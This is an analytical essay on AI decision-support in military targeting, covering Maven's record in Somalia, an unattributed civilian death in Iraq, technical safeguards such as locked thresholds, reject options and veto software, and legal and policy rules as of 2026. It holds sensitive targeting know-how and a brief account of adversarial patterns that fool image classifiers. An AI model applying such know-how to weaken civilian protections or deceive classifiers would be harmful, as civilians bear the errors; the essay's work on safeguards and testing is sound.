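In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof attributes these mistakes to how the Pentagon chooses targets, with or without AI. She writes that confirmation bias led American forces to kill at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten in Kabul in 2021. The Pentagon began to act on such cases in 2022, when it adopted a plan that included using AI to reduce risks to civilians. It then hired about 166 people to work on civilian harm, but under Hegseth it eliminated the positions and closed the offices.

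The causes that CNA found in more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm fit Crootof's argument. CNA (2024) lists breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and a failure to consider ways of limiting harm. Better software might improve understanding of the civilian environment, but someone would have to decide to use it for that. Crootof also cites a finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. If so, a force could check targets more carefully without losing much efficiency.

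Crootof expects AI to multiply the mistakes of a bad process and to be useful in a good one. Her argument implies that harm should vary with the rules and the people in command, even when the software stays the same.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US air campaign in Somalia allows a rough test. Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures used to calculate the deaths per 100 strikes and the ratios below.

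| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes alone therefore explain 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike explains the other 19. But some of those 19 deaths occurred only because both the number of strikes and the death rate rose. If all of these are attributed to the number of strikes, it explains 46 of the additional deaths. Splitting them evenly attributes about three-quarters of the increase to the number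 of strikes and a quarter to the higher rate.

The increase from 1 in 7 strikes (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153) could be chance. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would still occur roughly one time in four.

The most important alternative explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm done by each, even without Maven.

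The looser rules took effect in March 2017, nine months before Maven came into use, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Those nine months are the most informative part of the data because the loose rules applied without Maven. If the rate of harm jumped in March and stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose again once Maven was in use, Maven would be a more likely cause. The published totals do not separate these months, but Airwars could do so with its records of individual incidents.

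It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to strikes in the "after" period. The special operators in Somalia disconnected its first algorithms, and the Pentagon has not disclosed which later strikes used them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That supports the complaint that forces test such systems on the battlefield, but also suggests that controls there were already weak.

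Policy appears to have been the main influence on the number of strikes in later years. According to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), US forces carried out only 48 strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's presidency, when Maven was more mature than in 2017, and at least 207 since Trump returned to office. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a study of 884 US air operations in four countries also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorizing strikes, and to attacks at night, when families are at home.

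Counts of civilian deaths are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military accepts five deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* explains that Africa Command, which runs the campaign, accepts responsibility only when a preponderance of the evidence supports it. The command has reversed some earlier denials. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, so its figures could rise because more people reported deaths, even if the strikes were no more harmful. Its totals also combine civilians mistaken for targets with bystanders.

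Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. There were 2.4 times as many strikes, so the share that harmed civilians would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the number of harmful strikes constant. The recorded share went up. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no error rates.

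### A strike that the military could not trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

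Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had been at fault. A military spokesperson first answered that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second statement is right, the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because an inquiry with no record of the software's use would find no indication of it whether or not it had been used.

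It is unclear whether al-Rawi's death resulted from a misidentification. If the car was a valid target, his death was incidental harm. If the car was wrongly identified, the public does not know whether a person or a program made the error. The case matters because a record of the technology's role is missing. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. An armed force that does not record that role cannot compare its errors with and without AI, even internally.

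### The records that could settle the question

| Record | What it would establish | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether software flagged, scored or ranked each target | Which strikes AI influenced | The armed force, and possibly the supplier |
| Who the dead were, from evidence independent of the decision to attack | Which identifications were wrong | The armed force, families, hospitals and monitors such as Airwars |
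| Targets that reviewers rejected, with reasons | How many errors people caught before a strike | The armed force |
| The rules in force and the rank of the approving officer | How much of any change was due to policy | The armed force and its government |

Airwars and the families can often establish who died, but only the armed force can connect a death to a score the software gave. The comparison also needs many strikes, and the Somali data contain 217 in total. Suppose that people alone misidentify civilians in 5 per cent of strikes and that software halves this rate. An investigator would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

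The Iran campaign was large enough to study this question, but it may lack a comparison group. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. The few strikes without Maven probably differed in other ways, such as being more urgent.

Armed forces could avoid this problem by replaying old cases. Analysts who did not know the outcomes would judge archived footage and intelligence, some using the software and others working without it, and investigators would compare their answers with the findings of later inquiries. The cases would have to include people whom nobody attacked, because a set containing only strikes would leave out every civilian whom the original staff had correctly spared. The US military already has the footage from Kabul and an unusually thorough account of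 who was in the car.

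## Safeguards built into the system

Until armed forces measure their errors in this way, outsiders have to judge a technical safeguard by which cause of misclassification it addresses and how it can fail. Most safeguards address only one cause. An expiry date on intelligence might have taken the school at Minab off the target list, but it would not have protected the civil defence workers whom Lavender reportedly marked.

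| Safeguard | Cause it addresses | Publicly known testing or use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost ratio | Thresholds that fall when a force wants more targets | None |
| No-strike lists and maps | Protected sites that planners overlook | In use, with documented failures |
| Expiry dates on intelligence | Outdated entries in target databases | No automatic system known |
| "Uncertain" as a possible answer | Ambiguous cases forced into one of two classes | Mock-up of a display |
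| Recognition of emblems and surrender | Markings and gestures that attackers miss | Trials without published error rates |
| Software that can only stop an attack | Mistakes by the person ordering the strike | Concept only |
| Search for disqualifying facts | Signs of civilian use that reviewers missed | Reportedly in use in Maven, without published error rates |

### A cost ratio that output goals cannot change

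Before a campaign, a force can have its lawyers and commanders agree how much worse it is to flag a civilian than to miss a fighter, and derive the threshold from that ratio. If they decide that wrongly flagging a civilian is 19 times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold is 0.95. Analysts who run short of targets then cannot lower the threshold themselves. They have to ask the same group for a new ratio and justify it by a change in the danger from fighters or the harm to civilians, not by a shortage of names. The software can enforce this rule by locking the setting and logging every change.

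Locking the threshold would prevent staff from lowering it on days with few targets, as they reportedly did with Lavender. The force would also have to lock the definition of a target and the population the program examines. Otherwise, staff could lengthen the target list without changing the threshold, by counting police officers as fighters.

The force has to recalibrate the program for each new population, even with a locked threshold. Locking the threshold also makes the force less flexible. Soldiers under fire at a checkpoint may have good reason to accept more doubt than planners who have a week to decide. Lawyers and commanders can set separate ratios for such situations, but each additional category gives staff another chance to pick the most permissive one.

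No armed force appears to have published such a ratio. Doing so would be awkward, because the force would be disclosing how many misidentified civilians it considers as bad as one missed fighter.

### Exclusion lists and expiry dates

A no-strike list can work as a hard limit if the software cannot nominate anything inside the boundary of a listed site, whatever its score. Without such a limit, the list depends on people consulting it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) describes how that can fail. US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition repeatedly struck hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their locations and were on the no-strike list. The US attack and most of those in Yemen happened during dynamic targeting. Staff may skip the list when they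 have minutes to decide, but software can check coordinates against it almost instantly, even during dynamic targeting.

The list still has to include the site, even when a clinic has moved into a tent or private house or a school has just opened. During the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon's civilian protection centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System, which adds information about civilians to the map that targeting and intelligence staff use. The layer will go out of date unless someone maintains it, but according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine in the same year. Work on a shared store of civilian harm data also stalled. The Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence's *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (2026) reports that people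 widely describe Maven as "underused and poorly understood", and warns that no analytical system can reliably support commanders without validated inputs.

Hospitals and aid organizations could update their own entries on a map of protected sites. Devitt and colleagues describe Whiteflag, an open protocol for sending digital versions of protective signs and recording them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Its developers had taken it to level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, meaning it worked but still needed operational trials. A map of hospitals also helps a force that wants to bomb them, and Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities. Encryption lets a hospital choose who receives its location but cannot stop a recipient from misusing it. The ledger would at least prove that the attacker had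 received the message.

Expiry dates guard against entries that have become wrong. Each entry in the target database carries the date of its newest evidence, and after a set period the software stops nominating the target until someone has established its current use. The period might be a year for a barracks and only a few hours for a house where someone saw a militant. Officials reportedly had only seven-year-old images of the Minab building, so a one-year limit would have taken it off the list in 2020. The period has to run from the date of the evidence because, if it ran from the last review, each review that left the Minab entry uncorrected could have renewed it for another year.

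If a database holds 20,000 buildings and each needs a two-hour check every year, rechecking takes 40,000 hours a year, the work of about 24 full-time analysts. If a force does not hire them, much of its list may have expired by the first day of a war, when the force is most tempted to renew entries in bulk.

Only entries that permit an attack should expire. If a hospital's no-strike entry expired, the hospital would lose its protection just because nobody had checked on it. Keeping old no-strike entries means that some lawful targets, such as a closed clinic where fighters now store rockets, stay off limits until someone verifies the change.

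### "Uncertain" as an answer

A program that can only return "fighter" or "civilian" gives a definite answer even when the evidence barely favours one over the other. Developers can add a third answer, "uncertain", which sends the case to people for a full examination. Statisticians call this the reject option.

Let *R* be the cost of the examination, including staff time and the harm from mistakes that the examiners still make. As before, *p* is the probability that a man is a fighter, *B* the cost of missing a fighter and *C* the cost of flagging a civilian. Examination is the cheapest choice when *R* is smaller than both *p* × *B* and (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

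*R* / *B* < *p* < 1 − *R* / *C*

If *B* is 1, *C* is 9 and *R* is 0.3, the program leaves a man off the list when the probability that he is a fighter is below 0.3, flags him when it is above about 0.97, and sends him to examiners in between. If the program could not send him to examiners, it would flag him above 0.9. The option to send men to examiners therefore makes the program less likely to flag a civilian, and it gives the force a chance to find fighters between 0.3 and 0.9 whom the program would otherwise have dropped.

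The benefit disappears if the examiners have too many cases. They hurry and make more mistakes, which raises *R*. When *R* is 0.9, asking them never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability. Cases that nobody has examined by the deadline also have to stay off the list, because otherwise marking them "uncertain" only delays an attack.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* includes a mock-up of a submarine display with a simple safeguard. When the "military" and "civilian" scores for a fishing boat are too close, the display shows a warning over the main image and prompts the crew for help. This works only if the scores are roughly right, so the US Air Force's overconfident experimental program would seldom have triggered the warning.

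Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which answers to rule out, and it works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. For example, developers might set aside the records of 999 people whom investigators have confirmed as civilians, and not use them in training. To assess a new person, the program scores all 1,000 people on how much they look like fighters, and rules out "civilian" only if the new person is among the ten highest. If he is a civilian from the same population, he is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places, so the chance of wrongly ruling out "civilian" is 1 per cent. The developers use confirmed fighters in the same way to decide when to rule out "fighter". If the program can rule out neither answer, the result is "uncertain". If it rules out both, the person resembles neither group. People should examine both kinds of case.

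The 1 per cent limit holds even for a poor model. A model that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians will return "uncertain" about 98 per cent of the time, so it is useless but does little harm. But the limit assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the 999 and was selected in the same way, which statisticians call exchangeability. War often breaks this assumption. If investigators confirmed the 999 in peacetime, the limit no longer holds for families who flee at night and change phones.

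The limit also does not apply to each group separately. If aid workers make up 5 per cent of civilians and all the errors fall on them, the program wrongly rules out "civilian" for 20 per cent of aid workers while keeping its error rate across all civilians at 1 per cent. Developers can calibrate for aid workers separately, but only if they have enough confirmed aid workers. Because the limit applies only to the false positive rate, many of the people on the list may still be civilians where fighters are rare.

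Lavender's developers reportedly had no confirmed civilians in their data, so they would have had to identify some before they could set such a limit. No military test of conformal prediction in targeting appears to be public.

### Recognizing emblems and surrender

An object detector can learn to find a red cross the same way it learns to find a truck. Devitt and colleagues show an open-source detector marking tents and vehicles, and the red crosses on them, in a video of a mobile military hospital. In trials for an Australian defence research centre, two companies also had software recognize a person with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. The published images show successes but come without error rates.

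A detector that recognizes the red cross and red crescent could help when a pilot or analyst has overlooked one. But dust and darkness can hide emblems from the detector too, and an infrared sensor may not distinguish a coloured cross from its background. These emblems mark medical services, and most civilians display none, so recognizing them would not have prevented the strikes on the school at Minab or Zemerai Ahmadi's car in Kabul. Developers therefore have to make sure that the system never treats the absence of an emblem as evidence against someone.

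Aid convoys are at particular risk because they move in columns, often use armoured vehicles and are regularly in contact with armed groups. A model trained mainly on military activity could score them as likely targets. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that protective emblems seem to be missing from military training data, or treated as background, and that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers. It proposes a pass/fail test that a system would fail if it recommended a strike when a protective emblem was present. It also proposes that regional commanders certify that developers have tested the system on local aid organizations, many of which use their own logos.

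Surrender is harder to recognize, because it depends on a change in conduct that may take only seconds. Software might have to track a man as he drops his rifle and raises his hands. Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, gives the example of a drone whose software has no category for surrender. The software reports a fighter with raised hands as "still present in threat zone", and the operator approves the attack. Nardacci, founder of the Human Flag Association, proposes sending ambiguous cases to people and blocking the attack until they resolve the doubt. He adds that the system has to recognize surrender faster than the weapon's own decision cycle. Even fast recognition can fail if a wall hides the man's hands or he is too badly wounded to raise them.

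### Software that can stop an attack but never authorize one

The harm these detectors' mistakes can cause depends on what a force allows their output to do. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed "minimally just" AI, or MinAI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike. Software in the weapon then examines the target area and aborts the attack if it detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender that the planners had not expected. The software cannot select or approve a target. The alternative, "maximally just" AI, would decide whether an attack is permissible, including whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. That is a much harder problem, and an error could cause an unlawful attack.

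Devitt and colleagues list the possible combinations of what the operator and the machine perceive:

| Operator perceives | Machine perceives | If the object is protected | If the object is a lawful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | No attack | Target missed |
| Protected | Not protected | No attack, because the operator forbids it | Target missed because of the operator |
| Not protected | Protected | No attack, because the machine stops it | Target missed because of the machine |
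| Not protected | Not protected | Protected object attacked | Lawful attack |

An attack goes ahead only if neither the operator nor the machine classifies the object as protected. The machine changes the outcome only when it classifies the object as protected and the operator does not. It then stops the attack, whether that attack would have been wrongful or lawful.

Suppose that operators order attacks on 1,000 lawful targets and, by mistake, on 20 protected sites. If the software recognizes 80 per cent of the protected sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful targets as protected, it stops 16 wrongful attacks and 20 lawful ones. If a wrongful attack is counted as nine times as bad as stopping a lawful one, the software is clearly worthwhile. Some of the 20 lawful targets will still be there after a second look, though a mobile missile launcher may not be.

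The 80 per cent recognition rate has to hold for the sites that operators mistake for targets, which are likely to be the hardest to recognize. If an operator missed the emblem because the infrared image did not show it, software using the same image will probably miss it too. If the software recognized 30 per cent of these sites, it would save six of the 20.

The table also leaves out how operators might change their behaviour. In another invented case, operators working alone wrongly approve strikes on 5 of 100 protected sites, and the software catches four of the five errors. If operators then check less carefully because they trust the software, and wrongly approve strikes on 25 sites, the software still misses one in five. The force hits five sites, as many as it would have without the software. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven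 to flag stale data.

An enemy can exploit the design by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which the law prohibits, and that the Red Cross could help identify false markings. Their software reacts only to unexpected emblems, so planners who know about the truck can account for it before launch. Devitt and colleagues would also compare the emblem with the vehicle's shape, since a red cross on a tank is suspicious. But any rule for disregarding an emblem could also expose a real ambulance to attack, such as one that nobody has registered.

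Some subtler deceptions use patterns that mislead software but not people. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed limit sign every time. Other researchers found that standard detectors still recognized such signs, and attributed the first result partly to the use of perfectly cropped images. In 2018, Galliott and Scholz called for more research and for the code and training images to be made public so that anyone could look for weaknesses, although this would also help attackers find them.

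Neither publication reports a test of a weapon with such a veto. A force could apply the same principle to decision support by using one program to nominate targets and a second that can only remove targets from the list. The second program would need different training data, or it might repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Searching for reasons not to strike

After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that checks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for the errors it caught, the errors it missed or the valid targets it wrongly questioned. According to Palantalk's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology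 officer, has called Bloomberg's reporting on the strike inaccurate. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects the company's new emphasis on civilian protection with its challenge in a divided Washington. Palantir therefore has a commercial reason to promote such features, whether or not they work well.

What a tool like this can find depends on which sources it searches. At Minab, the old label and the old image did not contradict each other, so a search for inconsistencies between them might have found nothing. The tool would also have had to search public sources or the separate system that held the analyst's note.

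Reviewers may learn to dismiss objections from a tool that produces too many. If a tool checks 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly listed, and produces objections to 15 of the 20 and to 10 per cent of the valid ones, 15 of its 113 objections will be correct. The 20 analysts in the earlier example, with 480 working hours between them, could spend more than four hours on each objection and would probably find most of the 15 wrongly listed targets. The other five would be among the 887 targets without an objection, and they would be hit if the analysts treated the lack of an objection as clearance.

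The Pentagon has tried a related tool, an AI assistant that its civilian protection centre supplied with the centre's own reference material on civilian harm. A pilot version connected the assistant to Maven. In the 18th Airborne Corps exercise Scarlet Dragon, the assistant reportedly cut the time staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. If a two-hour check took 3.6 minutes instead, the same analysts could check all 1,000 targets in 60 hours, rather than only 240 in 480 hours.

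The Department of War gives no accuracy figure for the quick checks, which would benefit civilians greatly if they were as good as the slow ones. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) point out that nobody has independently verified the 97 per cent figure and that saving time is not the same as protecting civilians better. They worry that civilian protection is coming under the same pressure for speed as the rest of targeting.

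### What a test has to measure

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. Suppliers make the same mistake when they advertise a single accuracy figure. In the earlier example of a territory with a million adults, 3 per cent of them fighters, a program that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate. The strict threshold is 98.7 per cent accurate overall, although 26 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. The loose threshold is 96.9 per cent accurate, slightly less than flagging nobody, even though it finds 95 per cent of the fighters.

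A useful report gives the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of fighters missed separately. It also breaks each figure down by place, sensor, weather and type of civilian, and states how many cases each is based on.

The number of test cases matters because a program may pass a small test by luck. A program that wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians has just under a 5 per cent chance of making no such error in 299 independent trials (0.99^299). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is three divided by the number of trials.

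In an invented test, a program makes no errors at all, but the result means something different in each condition:

| Condition | Civilians tested | Wrongly flagged | Error rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1 per cent |
| Night, infrared | 300 | 0 | Below 1 per cent |
| Dust or rain | 30 | 0 | Below 10 per cent |
| Families fleeing an offensive | 0 | None tested | Unknown |

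A supplier could truthfully report 3,330 trials without an error, and a commander could then use the program in an offensive, even though the trials provide no evidence of how it performs in one. If the program wrongly flags one civilian during testing, the developers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show an error rate below 1 per cent. The trials also have to be independent, so 300 frames from a video of one farmer are closer to one trial than to 300.

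Testing the software alone is not enough, because the people using it may correct its errors or add their own. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the model together with its data, its display, its operators and their chain of command, at the pace of a real operation. They also say that the companies that make large language models mostly set their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover humanitarian law or military decision support.

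A new model or a major update may make different mistakes, so a force cannot assume that earlier test results still apply. Several thousand trials with trained staff would be hard to complete within the Pentagon's 30-day goal for deploying new models. Developers who correct a program after a failed test also need new cases for the next test, because they may have fitted the correction to the old cases. A force would therefore need a large archive of footage showing confirmed civilians in many places and conditions, and would have to withhold part of it from its suppliers.

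## Safeguards in law, command and oversight

Even a carefully tested program can do harm if commanders trust it too much or don't give their staff time to check its output. The law already governs those decisions through the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The treaty text doesn't mention software, so lawyers have had to work out what a commander must do to meet that duty when a program produces the target list.

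### What the duty to verify demands of a commander

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage, from defining a class of targets to finding a particular person, because carelessness at one stage can undo the care taken at another. He imagines a staff that gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. In the same way, even if a system correctly scores a man as a fighter, a strike that locates him by his phone can hit a neighbour who now has it.

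A commander first needs to know how often the program is wrong. Wolf calls this the rate of false positives, but his examples count errors among the people flagged, which is the false discovery rate. If that rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, he thinks using the program may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits. He does not say what rate would be too high, and the treaties set no limit.

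The error rate also affects which further checks the law requires. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay or lost targets. Suppose 1,000 people have been flagged, and spending an hour checking each one would remove half of the errors. If 200 are civilians, the check spares 100 of them, or one for every ten hours of work. If ten are civilians, it spares five, or one for every 200 hours. The law could require the check in the first case but not in the second. A commander who has never had the error rate measured cannot make this comparison, and so has little basis for claiming that a check was not feasible.

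Reviewers can look for errors in two ways. They can look at the proposal and some of the data behind it and ask whether it seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. They can also check a fact that the program has not used, as officers did when they checked that Lavender's targets were male. Checking a target's sex reveals only a few kinds of error, however. A recent photograph or a record of the man's job would usually reveal more.

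Israel says its analysts verify targets independently, whatever software suggested them. If its army does this in practice, it meets much of the duty. On Wolf's argument, however, the army must also take precautions when it chooses the program's features and threshold.

The symbols *p*, *B* and *C* from the threshold rule also help to decide when a check is worth the delay. Let *d* be the chance that the check exposes a wrong target, and *h* the chance that a real one escapes or attacks first while staff are checking. Ignoring staff time, the check is worthwhile when

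(1 − *p*) × *d* × *C* > *p* × *h* × *B*

If *p* is 0.95, *d* is 0.5 and *C* is nine times *B*, staff should check as long as *h* is below about 24 per cent. *h* is close to zero for a building that has stood on the same block for years, but it may be well over half for a missile launcher whose crew is preparing to fire. The usual military objection to checks, that delay leads to deaths and missed opportunities, is therefore strong for targets like the launcher but very weak for targets like the building.

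### Legal review before a system enters use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. A program that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, so a force might decide that the program needs no review. Wolf, however, says that classifying targets with such software is a method of warfare, in which case Article 36 would apply.

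The quality of a legal review depends on the test results behind it. Human Rights Watch warns that adopting systems in a hurry leaves legal reviewers without adequate information. It also objects to correcting a system's faults on the battlefield, because withdrawing the system later does not help the people it has already harmed.

The Pentagon has recently shortened reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal, but the release mentions no requirement to give reasons for an approval. These rules may be reasonable for weapons used against drones,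 which have nobody aboard, but in targeting they would make it easier to approve a doubtful system than to reject it.

Under the same policy, the services need not repeat a safety review when a system and its use are unchanged, unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible for a gun, but moving a classifier to another city can be a material change even if nobody has altered the software, because civilians there may behave differently.

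### Rules for autonomous weapons and what they leave out

The main US policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

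The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. It does not require this review for a platform such as Maven, which proposes targets to officers. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as pointing out and ranking potential targets, but these weapons generally need no senior review.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's summary of a Washington Post report (*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026).

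Targeting doctrine does apply to decision support, and the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it provides none. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

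The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons leave a similar gap. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they concern only weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike. A system is therefore outside their scope if an officer approves each of its proposals, even after only 20 seconds. A state could avoid rules for autonomous weapons by adding a human check that catches almost no errors.

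There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of system differently. A person can still reject the output of a decision-support system, and a rule for every program that informs a strike would also cover maps and translation software. Regulators could narrow such a rule to programs that score, rank or nominate people and objects as targets.

A draft text in the UN talks would have required humans to review targets selected by AI, the safeguard that decision support needs most. The United States and Russia forced the removal of this requirement in September 2026, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. 凤凰网 adds that the two countries also had requirements for predictable and reliable operation deleted. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the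 changes.

The states met again in November for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they hold the talks. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. On 21 November the conference gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

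### Proposals that would cover decision support

Decision support has its own, much weaker process at the UN. In June 2026 states and other groups held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, under a General Assembly resolution. In a briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, that the data are reliable, that people can trace how a system reached its output, and that attacks proceed no faster than the system's users can think. Human Rights Watch also criticized earlier international declarations for using "responsibility" in abstract terms, which can obscure duties that states already have.

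Armed forces have two strong objections to a moratorium. First, an enemy that ignored it would still have the faster software, and a force that obeyed might lose tools that could have recognized a school or an aid office. Second, the wording leaves unclear whether the moratorium covers an officer who reads an AI summary and then checks the facts himself. Supporters can reply that the ban would be temporary and would place the burden of proof on those who want to use untested systems. A narrower moratorium, covering only systems that nominate or score targets and have no independently measured error rate, would meet much of the second objection but not the first.

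In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Systems would also have to let operators intervene and take manual control. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to decision-support systems, depending on how the final law defines the covered systems.

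The draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Other Democrats also introduced bills, including one by Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which the committee left out. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put strong limits in the final law.

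The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, but it would also make the department's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. Negotiations were apparently still going on in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported on plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

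| Rule or proposal | Does it cover decision support? | Latest known position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not | Update ordered in June, none published by late September |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Yes | Revised in April, not released to the public |
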